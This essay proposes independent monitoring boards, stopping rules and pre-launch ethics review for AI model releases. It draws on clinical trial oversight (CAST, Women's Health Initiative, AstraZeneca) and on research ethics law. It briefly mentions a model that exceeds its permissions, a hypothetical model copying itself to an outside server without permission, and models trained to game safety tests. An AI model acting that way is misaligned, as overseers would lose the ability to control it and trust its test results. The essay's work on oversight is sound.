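# Independent ethics review and stopping rules for AI releases: what would trigger a halt, and who would decide

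## What data and safety monitoring boards do, and why they are proposed for AI

A data and safety monitoring board is a group of outside experts who review a clinical trial's results as they come in and recommend that the trial continue, change or stop. Medical researchers have used these boards since the 1960s, often with stopping rules written before the data arrived. A stopping rule specifies an observable condition, the action that follows, who takes it and by when. More recently, people worried about powerful AI have asked whether AI releases need something similar.

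Suppose a company has a new model ready to launch, and a late test turns up something worrying. The engineers have spent months on the model, the sales team has promised it to customers, and most of the people deciding whether to delay the launch hold shares that will be worth more if it goes ahead. OpenAI faced such a choice in the autumn of 2026. It shelved its newest model after tests raised doubts about whether the model followed users' instructions and kept within its permissions, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). The argument for an outside board rests on the worry that another company, or OpenAI under more pressure, might release its model anyway.

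### Who does what in a clinical trial

Four parties share the work of a drug trial. The sponsor, usually a manufacturer or a public funder, pays for the trial and runs it. An ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) examines the plan before the first patient enrols. In this ethics review, the committee checks that the risks to people are as low as the design allows, and reasonable given the expected benefits and what researchers will learn. The monitoring board starts work once patients are taking the drug. At the end, the regulator (in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration, or FDA) decides whether the company may sell it.

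The ethics committee keeps some responsibility after the trial begins, but it usually can't do the board's job. The anaesthesiologist Van Norman (2021) explains why in *Data Safety and Monitoring Boards Should Be Required*. Most committees wait for reports from the investigators, who are hardly impartial. They also have many other studies to review, lack specialist knowledge of each one, and rely on the study's own statistician.

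A data and safety monitoring board sees a trial's outcomes separately for each group, and according to the FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), it is often the only body that does. In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug and who is getting the comparison treatment, and the ethics committee generally sees only pooled figures. Seeing the groups separately matters most for harms that also occur without the drug. Some older patients will have heart attacks during any long trial, so one more is weak evidence about the drug, while a higher rate in the treated group is much stronger evidence.

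A board meets for interim looks, which are scheduled reviews of the data before the trial ends. The sponsor and investigators may attend an open session on matters such as recruitment and dropouts. They then leave, and the members discuss the comparative results with the statistician who prepared them. The board usually recommends continuing the trial. It can also recommend a lower dose, tighter eligibility rules, a warning to participants, or a pause in enrolment until an uncertainty is resolved. It can recommend ending the trial if the drug is doing harm, if it has clearly worked, or if the trial no longer has a realistic chance of showing that it works.

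A board's recommendations are advisory, and the FDA says explicitly that the sponsor makes the final decision. The advice carries weight partly because other people are likely to hear of it. The FDA asks sponsors to report every safety recommendation a board makes, and ethics committees must be told of significant new information. But the board cannot halt a trial by itself, and an AI board copied from this arrangement could not halt a release by itself either.

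### Where the boards came from, and what a charter contains

In 1967 an advisory group under Bernard Greenberg reported to the US National Heart Institute on how to run large trials across many hospitals. The group wrote that a "mechanism must be developed for early termination" (quoted in Northwestern University, 2019). It reasoned that someone had to look at the interim results to keep patients safe, and that the people who had designed and run a trial could not be fully objective about them. It therefore wanted senior scientists who knew the field but contributed no data to the study. People now make nearly the same argument about AI companies.

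Government agencies adopted the boards first, and industry followed in the 1990s. From 1998, the US National Institutes of Health required a board for every late-stage trial it sponsored at more than one centre. The FDA's current guidance is *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006); the FDA has not finalised the 2024 draft that would replace it. The agency requires a board only for emergency research on patients who cannot give consent. It generally recommends one for controlled trials that compare rates of death or serious illness, but not for most clinical studies.

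Some boards sit inside the sponsor's own organisation. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative defines these internal boards separately from external ones (CTTI, 2025). External boards are the relevant model for AI, because an internal board would leave the company assessing its own work.

Each board works under a charter, a written agreement between the board and the sponsor on what the board is for and how it will operate. The charter states the questions the board must address and the recommendations it may make. The FDA wants it to cover at least:

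- who sits on the board, who votes, and how the sponsor checks members for conflicts of interest;
- how often the board meets, who may attend, and what would prompt an extra meeting;
- which analyses the board will see and when, including any safety analyses planned in advance;
- who prepares the confidential results, and who else may see them.

Everyone should agree to the charter before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrols. Otherwise, outsiders could suspect that someone changed the procedures to fit the data.

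Trial board charters are hard to obtain. *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* (Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examines 13, too few to generalise from confidently. Four came from requests to the teams behind 18 published Covid-19 trials, and the rest from trial registries, journal supplements and court records. All 13 made the board advisory. Ten set numerical stopping boundaries with no further guidance on how to apply them. Three required the sponsor or trial leaders to respond to a recommendation within a set time. Only two covered disagreements between the board and those running the trial. One provided for an outside arbitrator, and the other let the board disband but forbade its members to announce what they had recommended. A charter for an AI board would need to handle disagreements better, because a company can easily ignore a board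 if it has no duty to respond.

### How an AI model reaches the public

A developer trains an AI model by running a very large amount of data through a network of computers for weeks or months and adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Employees may then start using the model for their own coding and research, sometimes well before outsiders know it exists. Testing overlaps with this internal use. Company staff test what the model can do and how it behaves, and outside evaluators may join them. According to Tech Policy Press, the nonprofit research organisation METR gets access to OpenAI and Anthropic models before deployment.

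Many companies then choose a staged release, giving the model to a small group and widening access as evidence comes in. General release opens it to anyone who signs up, while the weights stay on servers the company controls. Some developers also publish the weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. The order varies, and a company can skip steps.

Staged release is the way of releasing an AI model that most resembles a clinical trial. The FDA has noted that a board may have no chance to act if a trial finishes quickly, and suggested building in pauses so that the board can review the data before another group enrols. AI developers could pause in the same way before each expansion of access, provided that someone outside the launch team reviews the evidence before the next group gets the model.

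A halt can stop a training run, internal use, a release, or a model already in use. How much a company can undo varies a good deal among these four cases.

Pausing a training run is almost fully reversible, because developers save copies of the model as training proceeds and can resume from the latest one. A pause still leaves hardware idle and loses time, which may be a serious disadvantage in a race with competitors.

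A company can end internal use of a model quickly by withdrawing its employees' access. But code the model has already written may still be running in the company's systems, possibly including the ones that will train the next model, and engineers would have to find and check it.

Holding back a release is the easiest halt to reverse, because the company can launch later. Until then, the public is not exposed to the model, but people who would benefit from it have to wait.

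Withdrawing a model already in use is harder. A company that runs the model on its own machines can switch it off or restore an earlier version, but it cannot take back answers the model has given or actions it has completed. Customers will also have built their work around the model. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that hospital staff can lose skills they no longer practise, which makes it difficult to take a failing system offline. They suggest that professionals regularly practise high-impact tasks without AI.

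Published weights cannot be recalled. The developer or a hosting site can delete the download page, but copies that people have already saved will still work. A halt can therefore keep an open-weight model out of other people's hands only if it comes before publication.

Monitoring boards in clinical trials also depend on conditions that an AI release may not have. A trial has a comparison group, an end date and participants who agreed to take part. Most importantly, the sponsor deliberately does not see the interim comparison, so the board knows more than the company does. An AI developer, by contrast, runs the tests, holds the usage records and decides what outsiders may see. An AI monitoring board would need guaranteed access to evidence for its independence to be worth much.

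### Proposals for hospital AI

Medicine has gone furthest in using these boards for AI, mainly because a medical AI tool can be the treatment under study in an ordinary trial. *Nurse-Led Large Language Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications*, the protocol for a trial with heart bypass patients, gives an independent board unblinded safety reports at 25%, 50% and 75% of planned enrolment, with extra meetings if needed. AI errors under the protocol include failing to raise a high-risk alert in the 48 hours before a serious complication or unplanned readmission, and raising a series of high-risk alerts when nothing is wrong. The board must determine whether such errors come from the model, poor data or how people use the chatbot.

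Other proposals give this role to the ethics committee or the hospital. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* proposes a three-stage review. At the last stage, researchers must show the committee a plan that states which measures of performance, safety and fairness they will track, how often, who will review the results, and which thresholds will lead them to change, suspend or end the study. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* similarly calls for written criteria for suspending a system, including performance below a preset threshold, a confirmed adverse event and a request from the ethics committee. Under *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a hospital oversight body approves the intended use, monitoring measures and review schedule before deployment, and a new software version can lead it to reconsider that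 approval.

In each case the people running the project still have to choose the numbers. This may be especially hard for general language models, because one model does many jobs. Kellogg and colleagues propose monitoring capabilities that many tasks share, such as summarising. A hospital could then pool errors from discharge notes, visit records and patient instructions, and detect those too rare to notice in any one of them. They leave the error thresholds to be worked out with experience.

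Practice lags well behind this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a plan for post-deployment surveillance in only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA. Evidently a regulator can let a product onto the market without anyone having planned to monitor it there. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices to registered prospective trials, and only three had studies that measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The UK medicines regulator has tried to gather evidence before formal approval, through a 13-month real-world evaluation of AI tools that ended in May 2026 (GMJ News, *UK medicines regulator completes second phase of AI sandbox*, 2026).

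### Proposals for general-purpose models

Most proposals for general-purpose models are only outlines. They tend to be based more on regulators, which approve products before sale, than on monitoring boards, which keep watching afterwards.

An early proposal came from a commentary in Fortune (2022), published before ChatGPT, which called for companies to have an internal review board with members from inside and outside the organisation. The board would cover AI projects of every kind. Its head would have to sign off on each project, much as a bank's chief risk officer does, and the board could veto any of them, which is more power than a clinical board has.

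Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate nicknamed the "Godfather of AI" (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*), argued in October 2026 that AI should need approval similar to the FDA's for drugs. In a podcast interview reported by 凤凰网, he said that a drug company has to convince the agency before it can sell anything, that this costs something like a billion dollars, and that AI should face at least that much. His proposal would put the burden of proof on AI companies but leaves open what would count as proof.

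The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) is much more detailed. The institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts and compared general-purpose models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. It concluded that the models may pose equal or greater risks. Under its plan, developers would notify a regulator of large training runs, undergo outside audits and have to demonstrate safety to get approval before going to market. If harmful effects, misuse or security weaknesses appeared later, the law would require developers, companies building on the model and hosting sites to restrict, suspend or retire the model.

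That last duty comes close to a stopping rule, but the recommendation does not specify how much harm would trigger it. None of the institute's 16 recommendations creates a standing board to review the data on a schedule, and the institute accepts that defining the approval gate will take significant work. It also acknowledges objections to its own proposal, including that compliance costs could entrench the largest companies and that regulators may rely too heavily on industry expertise. The objection that seems hardest to answer is that the FDA mostly judges products in narrow uses. A general-purpose model has no single stated purpose to test it against, as a drug does, because people can use it for whatever they think of.

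For that reason, some researchers put more weight on what happens after launch. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues at Stanford University argue that many risks depend on context and may show up only in use, so testing before release can never catch them all. They propose adverse event reporting like that in healthcare and transport, with structured reports from developers and from the people and firms using the models. The Ada Lovelace Institute has separately argued for monitoring models after deployment. Either system could supply a board with data, but someone would still need the authority to act on it.

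Government testing before release is more developed, at least for security risks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Tech Policy Press published an argument that this testing, however rigorous, is not independent of industry influence, and that a serious alternative would operate outside the industry and examine public concerns such as privacy as well as national security.

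The phrase "stopping rule" also has a narrower meaning in AI research. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) tells researchers to set numerical thresholds in advance for pausing enrolment or halting data collection, for instance when too many participants give identical answers. Those rules protect the quality of a study and would not stop a model's release. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) is more relevant because it contains a protocol for testing release gates by counting how often they block a safe system (a false alarm) and how often they pass a risky one (a missed harm).

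## How clinical trial boards have used the power to stop

Monitoring boards have ended trials that were harming people, but not automatically when a result crossed a limit. Members have usually checked the data before deciding whether to stop. One board continued a trial after the drug had passed its limit for success. In another trial, no harm had reached its limit and the board could not agree on what to do, so the sponsor ended the trial.

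### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats die at about four times the rate of those who don't. In the 1980s, doctors increasingly treated these patients with encainide and flecainide, which suppress the extra beats very well. Regulators had approved both drugs for serious arrhythmias. Most doctors assumed that reducing the extra beats would reduce deaths, though no trial had shown this.

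The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored a trial to find out. DeMets and Friedman describe the design in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Each patient first tried one or more of three drugs (the third was moricizine) until one suppressed at least 80% of the extra beats. The researchers then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a matching placebo. They planned to enrol 4,400 people and hoped to see 30% fewer sudden deaths.

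The investigators had designed the statistics to detect a benefit. The board first met in March 1987, three months before enrolment began. It asked for stronger evidence of benefit and recommended a matching limit for harm, which nobody expected to need. The board called the harm limit advisory because members wanted to be free to act before or after the results reached it.

The board saw its first results in September 1988. Members had chosen not to know which group was taking the drugs, so the groups were labelled X and Y. Among 1,147 patients, 3 had died suddenly in group X and 19 in group Y. These 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number the trial was designed to observe, so the board made no recommendation, kept the X and Y labels and planned to meet again in six months.

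The trial's statistical centre continued its monthly counts and warned the institute in late January 1989 that the gap had widened. On a conference call on 2 March, the board learned which group was taking the drugs. It asked staff to verify the treatment codes and to search the clinics for unreported deaths. When the board met in mid-April, the results had passed the limit for harm. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo. The drugs had multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5. Although the trial had recorded only 15% of the sudden deaths it was designed to collect, the board recommended dropping both drugs, and the institute heard the same day.

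The September count of 3 deaths against 19 would have crossed the harm limit if the board had applied it, but the count was incomplete because some clinics were slow to report deaths. The complete count for that date was 10 against 22, which would not have crossed the limit. If the board had stopped the trial in September, its evidence would have weakened within weeks, and doctors who believed in the drugs might well have kept prescribing them. The delay did harm patients in the trial, though. DeMets and Friedman conclude that a board needs current data from the start.

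The limit covered all three drugs together, and the board used its own judgement to separate them. Few patients had taken moricizine, and the early results slightly favoured it, so the board let the moricizine part continue with a new design. In the original trial every patient had taken an active drug during the try-out period, so nobody could tell whether the drugs had caused the deaths in that period. The new design gave some patients a placebo for the first two weeks. By April 1991 there had been 12 sudden deaths on moricizine in those two weeks and 3 on placebo. This had not reached the harm limit, and the board waited three months. In July the count was 15 to 3, the main trial had less than a 10% chance of showing a benefit, and the board recommended ending it.

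### The Women's Health Initiative

By the early 1990s, observational studies suggested that women who took hormones after menopause had 40% to 50% less heart disease. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Women's Health Initiative investigators, 2002) reports a trial that tested this by giving 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 either a combined hormone pill or a placebo. The investigators planned to follow the women for about eight and a half years. Their main safety concern was breast cancer.

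Hormone therapy could prevent one disease while causing another, so the board overseeing the Women's Health Initiative trials had to decide in advance how to weigh the two. *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes how the board rehearsed stopping decisions. Statisticians invented sets of interim results, some better than expected and some worse, and asked each board member whether to stop or continue. Members could also say they were unable to decide.

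The statisticians used the answers to write a two-part rule. The board would consider stopping for harm if the results for one of the monitored diseases crossed its limit and a "global index" also pointed towards overall harm. The index recorded when each woman first had a serious condition on a fixed list or died of another cause. The board would accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit because the participants were healthy volunteers.

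The first surprise was that heart attacks, strokes and blood clots began to rise early. The plan handled this badly because its main statistic gave little weight to early events, on the assumption that hormones take years to act. The board asked for a second set of figures that counted early events in full, and in 2000 and 2001 it had the investigators warn participants. The trial continued because no single disease had crossed its limit and the overall balance was still uncertain. *Monitoring the randomized trials of the Women's Health Initiative* (Wittes, Barrett-Connor and colleagues, 2007), the board's own account, reports that the board spent several years considering what to recommend.

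The breast cancer score crossed its limit in the spring of 2002. The analysts expressed each difference as a Z-score, which is the difference divided by the amount that chance alone would typically produce, with negative scores meaning harm. The breast cancer score was −3.19 against a limit of −2.32, and the global index was −1.62, where the plan required a score below −1. The staff then added two more months of data to check that this was not a temporary fluctuation, and the breast cancer score was still past the limit at −2.92. On 31 May the board unanimously recommended stopping, and the institute's director, who was at the meeting, accepted.

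The added risk to any one woman was small. For every 10,000 women taking the pill for a year, there were about eight more breast cancers, eight more strokes, eight more clots in the lungs and seven more cases of heart disease. There were also six fewer bowel cancers and five fewer hip fractures, and overall death rates did not differ. For a pill meant to keep healthy people well, the risks outweighed the benefits. Critics questioned the breast cancer result, partly because it was only borderline statistically significant in the simpler analysis in the published paper. Longer follow-up has supported the board. *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* gives a 28% higher rate of breast cancer with the combined pill.

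A sister trial tested estrogen alone in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. In November 2003 strokes were close to the harm limit but had not crossed it, and the index was neutral. The board could not agree on what to do. The institute, which sponsored the trial, appointed a separate committee to review the results and ended the trial in February 2004, although the stopping rule did not require it and the board had not recommended it. Women who had taken estrogen were later found to have 21% less breast cancer than those on placebo, so the two pills did not have the same effects.

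### The AstraZeneca dispute

The board monitoring AstraZeneca's vaccine trial objected to a press release, and the trial continued. The trial had enrolled 32,449 adults in the United States, Chile and Peru, about two-thirds of whom received the vaccine (Global Autoimmune Institute, *NIH Releases Statement Regarding AstraZeneca Vaccine*, 2021). On 22 March 2021 the company announced that the vaccine was 79% effective against symptomatic Covid-19, based on an interim analysis of 141 cases (BioSpace, *U.S. Officials*).

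Over the previous two months, the board had seen less favourable estimates, between 69% and 74%, and had advised AstraZeneca to include them, according to National Geographic. It now wrote to the company and to government agencies that AstraZeneca had chosen the most favourable figure over the most recent and complete one. "Decisions like this are what erode public trust in the scientific process," the board wrote, in a letter quoted by Fortune (2021). One of the agencies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, made the concern public in a statement issued after midnight, which Michigan Public (2021) called unusual.

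Within three days the company lowered its efficacy figure to 76% (Paton and Cortez, 2021, *AstraZeneca revises vaccine efficacy down to 76% after criticism of U.S. trial*). That was only three points lower and still above the whole range the board had seen, so the original claim was less misleading than the letter implied. No stopping rule covered misleading publicity, and the board could not order a correction. It got one because it knew the data and could write directly to the government. AI companies publish their own test results when they launch a model, so an outside board with the same knowledge and access might be useful even if it never halted a release.

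### The cost of stopping early

Boards can also stop a trial because the treatment appears to work, but the apparent benefit may be partly due to luck. Early results vary widely by chance, so a rule that ends a trial when the results look very good will tend to end it when chance has inflated them.

One board avoided this in a trial of candesartan for heart failure, which Van Norman recounts. At the fourth interim analysis, the drug appeared to cut deaths by 24%, enough to cross the limit for stopping for benefit, but the board voted to continue. The difference in deaths then shrank until it just missed statistical significance, while the longer trial also showed other benefits, including fewer hospital stays for heart failure.

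In *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010) measured how much trials stopped early for benefit exaggerate treatment effects. They compared 91 of these trials with 424 trials that addressed the same 63 questions but were not stopped early for benefit. For each question, they divided the relative risk in the stopped trials by the relative risk in the others, where relative risk is the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it. The average ratio was 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the other trials showed that a drug cut the risk by 20%, the stopped trials would on average show a cut of about 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the other trials showed no statistically significant benefit.

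The exaggeration was greatest in trials with fewer than 500 outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks. Having a formal stopping rule did not reduce it once the researchers allowed for the number of events.

Several statisticians thought the comparison was unfair. Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010) pointed out in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* that trials stop early because their results are good, so sorting trials by whether they stopped also sorts them by result and makes the stopped ones look better. In another letter, Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming agreed that stopped trials tend to overstate the benefit, but argued that known statistical methods can correct for this. They saw serious ethical problems in continuing to assign patients to a treatment that is clearly worse at preserving life just to get a more precise number. Bassler's group replied that the ratio was still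 0.85 when they added the stopped trials to the comparison, which their critics should have preferred. The right figure is probably between 0.71 and 0.85, and an error of that size is large for someone deciding whether a drug is worth its side effects.

An AI company would face the same problem if it ended a limited release early and opened the model to everyone because the first results looked good. Few serious incidents would have occurred by then, and Bassler and colleagues found the most exaggeration when events were few. Early signs of harm can be exaggerated too, as the heart drug board discovered when 3 against 19 became 10 against 22. But expanding too early is the worse mistake, because a company can lift an unnecessary halt when better data arrive but can't undo what a harmful model did while everyone had access to it. This is a good reason to follow the Women's Health Initiative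 and require less evidence to pause a release than to expand it.

Who makes the decision also matters. Van Norman cites a review of 143 trials that stopped early for benefit. Only 85 of them involved a monitoring board. In 34 others, the trial's leaders or sponsor decided without a board's recommendation, and the reports on the rest did not identify who decided.

### Whether the comparison holds for AI

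An AI release differs from a drug trial in at least six ways, some of them much more damaging to the comparison than others.

A company that gives a new model to everyone at once has no control group to compare its users with. If reports of fraud rise the next month, the model may be the cause, or fraud may have been rising anyway. A company that releases in stages could choose the first users at random from a waiting list and compare them with the people still waiting. The moricizine trial added a comparison group partway through and got a much clearer answer. Comparing users with people on the waiting list would work for harms to the users themselves, such as bad medical advice, but it would work poorly for harms to other people, because the victim of an AI-assisted scam may never have used the model.

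Trial participants agree to take a risk, and the Women's Health Initiative could write to its participants when the risk changed. Many of the people an AI model might harm haven't agreed to any risk, and the company doesn't know who they are. Their lack of consent is a weak argument against having a board, since the FDA requires one for emergency research without consent. But an AI board couldn't warn these people individually and let them withdraw, so it would have to warn the public or halt sooner.

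The heart drug board knew that it had seen 5% of the expected deaths, and later 15%, and set its stopping limits accordingly. A released model has no end date, so a board that keeps checking it against an ordinary threshold will eventually raise a false alarm by chance. Treating each stage of a release as a separate trial, with a fixed length and a planned number of checks, would solve much of this problem, but it would not catch harms that are slow to appear. Breast cancer rates in the hormone trial's two groups were similar for the first four years, and AI companies are unlikely to hold a model at a limited stage for that long. Some monitoring would have to continue after the last stage.

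An AI developer may update a model, its instructions or its safety filters while the board is still collecting data, whereas a pill's contents stay the same throughout a trial. Trial boards have faced a similar problem when circumstances changed around a treatment. In a German trial of antibody-rich plasma for Covid-19, described in *Anti-SARS-CoV-2 antibody-containing plasma improves outcome in patients with hematologic or solid cancer*, the Omicron variant took over before enrolment was complete, and nobody knew whether the stored plasma worked against it. Enrolment had also slowed, and the board recommended closing recruitment at 77% of the target. An AI company could agree in advance which updates are large enough to restart data collection, and hold all others until the board's next review. It would need an exception for urgent security fixes, which it might be tempted to use often.

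The most serious difference from clinical trials is that some harms from AI may be too rare to count. Even with 16,608 women, the hormone trial took about five years to establish differences of fewer than ten cases per 10,000 women a year. A model might help someone release a dangerous virus only once, so a board that waited for a statistically significant number of attacks would be useless.

A popular model has far more users than any trial has patients, so harms that are rare per user may still occur often enough to count, if someone records them. A handful of cases can also be enough if they are strange enough. *COVID-19 Vaccines*, a review of the vaccines and their safety, describes how the United States temporarily paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six people developed severe clots in unusual places, such as the brain, along with low platelet counts. For the AstraZeneca vaccine,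 by contrast, the European regulator compared reports of clots with the number expected in the general population, found no excess, and recommended continuing. If a model copied itself to an outside server without permission, that would be enough to show that something had gone wrong, even without a control group.

A board could also watch for warning signs that come before a catastrophe, such as a model's score on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. In the heart drug trial, the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, which were a warning sign of death, but more patients died. A company that trained its model to do better on a safety test could likewise improve the score without making the model safer. I would therefore trust a bad test result as grounds for a halt much more than a good one as proof of safety, since a mistaken halt mostly causes delay.

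A board at one company cannot halt a rival's model, but it can produce evidence that others act on. After the heart drug trial, both manufacturers' drug labels were narrowed to life-threatening arrhythmias (Pink Sheet, *BRISTOL-MYERS' ENKAID, RIKER's TAMBOCOR WILL BE INDICATED ONLY FOR LIFE-THREATENING ARRHYTHMIAS*). Researchers testing a nasal Covid-19 vaccine at Oxford paused enrolment for four weeks when clots appeared in people who had received injected vaccines of a related type (*Tolerability and immunogenicity of an intranasally-administered adenovirus-vectored COVID-19 vaccine*). But when the World Health Organization reviewed hydroxychloroquine for possible heart damage, researchers running a trial in Pakistan asked their own board to check, and they carried on after it found no added risk (*Effectiveness of early pharmaceutical interventions in symptomatic COVID-19 patients*). AI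 companies in a race have stronger reasons to carry on than most of these researchers did, and sharing evidence will not remove those reasons.

### Which parts carry over

The heart drug board's timing is the most useful thing to copy. The board recommended a harm limit before the first patient enrolled, when nobody thought it would matter, so nobody could later accuse it of choosing a limit to fit the deaths. An AI board should likewise write down its limits and practise on invented results before a release. It should be free to act before a limit is reached, and should give written reasons if it lets a release continue after that point. It should also be able to tell a regulator when a company misreports the evidence.

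A board overseeing AI releases would have to act faster than these trial boards did. In the heart drug trial, nearly three months passed between the statisticians' warning and the recommendation to stop. In the hormone trial, the recommendation came about eight weeks after the first limit was crossed. Participants kept taking the drugs in the meantime. A new AI model could reach millions more people in that time, so crossing a limit should immediately freeze any further expansion while the board checks the data.

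An AI review board could use the statistical limits from clinical trials only for harms common enough to count, such as bad advice or failed tasks. For the worst harms, it would need a list of specific events and test results, any one of which would be enough to stop a release.

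## Reviewing the ethics of a release before launch

A monitoring board starts work only after people are using a model, and by then some of the harm may be permanent. An ethics review before launch, like the one before a drug trial, could prevent some of that harm. In the United States, an AI company can usually launch a model without one, even if it plans to watch how users react and adjust the model accordingly.

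### Why research ethics law rarely covers a launch

The main US rules on research ethics are called the Common Rule because many federal agencies share them. They apply to research on people that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living person about whom an investigator gathers information, for example by talking to them or changing their surroundings.

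A launch can fit parts of these definitions. Suppose a company gives half its users a new version of a chatbot and compares how long each group keeps talking. The company is systematically changing people's surroundings and gathering information about them. But it wants to improve a product rather than add to general knowledge, and usually no federal agency funds or regulates the work. If the company planned to publish the comparison as a scientific paper, the work would look much more like research, but the Common Rule still wouldn't apply without a federal connection. The rule would cover a federally funded trial of the same chatbot in a hospital.

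A Facebook experiment shows how much leeway a company can have to test its users. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to find out whether emotions spread online. It hid some of their friends' posts that contained positive words from one group, and some that contained negative words from another. People who saw fewer positive posts went on to use about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. Facebook treated users' acceptance of its data policy, when they opened their accounts, as informed consent.

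The journal that published the study later attached an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, in which its editor, Verma, worried that Facebook might not have followed the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out. He also wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. Two of the three authors had been at Cornell University, but Cornell's ethics board decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. The experiment escaped review even though it was meant to produce general knowledge, had university authors and led to a journal article. The law is even less likely to require review of an ordinary product launch.

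Ethics review does not necessarily stop a project that later raises ethical concerns. In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum to see whether they could change people's views. The university had approved the study and stood by its approval afterwards, though the lead researcher received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university also said the results would not be published.

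Extending the Common Rule unchanged to AI launches would also leave out many of the people at risk. Under the rule, an ethics committee should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the research findings, such as effects on public policy. That may be sensible for a drug trial, but a launch review would also have to consider harm to people who never use the model.

### A procedure for the review

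Apart from that exclusion, the Common Rule is a good model for a launch review. The company would first submit a file that describes what the model does, who will be able to use it and who else it could affect. The file should also contain the test results, including the bad ones, the planned safeguards, the stages of the release, and what the company will monitor at each stage.

A company's file for ethics review should pair each serious risk with a safeguard that the reviewers can test, not just list the risks. Stanford University has reviewed the social risks of AI research proposals since 2020, and *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers in early submissions would name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. The form now also requires them to state a principle for dealing with the risk and the specific design decision that puts it into practice. A company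 with a launch date has even more reason than these researchers to play risks down.

The reviewers would then work through a set of questions. Ethics committees already ask versions of most of them:

- Who bears the risk, and who gains? The Common Rule requires a fair choice of subjects and risks that are reasonable given the benefits. Reviewers of a launch should leave the company's revenue out of the benefits, since almost any launch would pass if they counted it.
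- Who has not agreed to the risk? This includes people whom users talk about, imitate or target, as well as users who clicked through terms they hadn't read.
- What happens to children and people in distress? The Common Rule calls for additional safeguards when subjects are likely to be vulnerable to undue influence.
- What could the company not reverse? Publishing a model's weights belongs here, and so does a death.
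- Could the company learn the same thing, or deliver the same benefit, with less risk? A smaller first release will often be the answer.

An ethics committee can approve a study, require changes before approving it, or refuse. If it refuses, it must give written reasons and let the researchers respond. A launch review could use the same three decisions, with approval covering only the next stage of the release. Under the Common Rule, officials of a university or hospital can block a study that the committee has approved, but they cannot approve one that it hasn't approved. This is probably the most valuable provision to copy, because it would let a company be more cautious than its reviewers but not less cautious.

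Companies update their models too often for a full committee to meet about every update. Under the Common Rule, a single experienced reviewer can approve minor changes to an approved study, but only the full committee can reject them. Researchers must wait for approval before changing anything, unless the change is needed to remove an immediate hazard to participants. The same exception would let an AI company fix a dangerous fault immediately and explain the fix to the reviewers afterward.

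The committee must record in its minutes who attended, how many members voted for, voted against or abstained, why it required changes, and how it resolved disputed issues. It keeps the minutes for at least three years, and federal officials can inspect them. For an AI release, the minutes should also list the harms that reviewers expected, so that the monitoring board can check whether the company is collecting data on them.

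### Reviews at Stanford and the Mayo Clinic

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review has influence because researchers who win a grant from the university's AI institute don't receive the money until they have completed the review. Two academics read each proposal, one from a field close to the project and one from a more distant field. They write comments and score their level of concern from 1 to 5, but the researchers never see the score. The whole panel then discusses the most worrying proposals and decides which teams have to respond.

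In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six of the large ones and 10 of the 35 small ones, but eventually supported all 41. Of the 23 lead researchers who answered a survey about the small grants, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the scheme, say they don't know how the researchers would have behaved without it, and that a few had applied partly because of it. The survey is reasonable evidence that review can change plans, but it can't show whether the changes prevented any harm.

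Some of the changes were modest. One team wanted to build a sensor that measures stress at work, and recognised that oppressive employers might use it to watch their staff. In its first statement, the team promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features, and the team proposed ways to protect its own data, which didn't address how employers might use a finished product. The panel then accepted a commitment to explain the privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper from the project, which might influence other engineers but wouldn't stop an employer from misusing the sensor.

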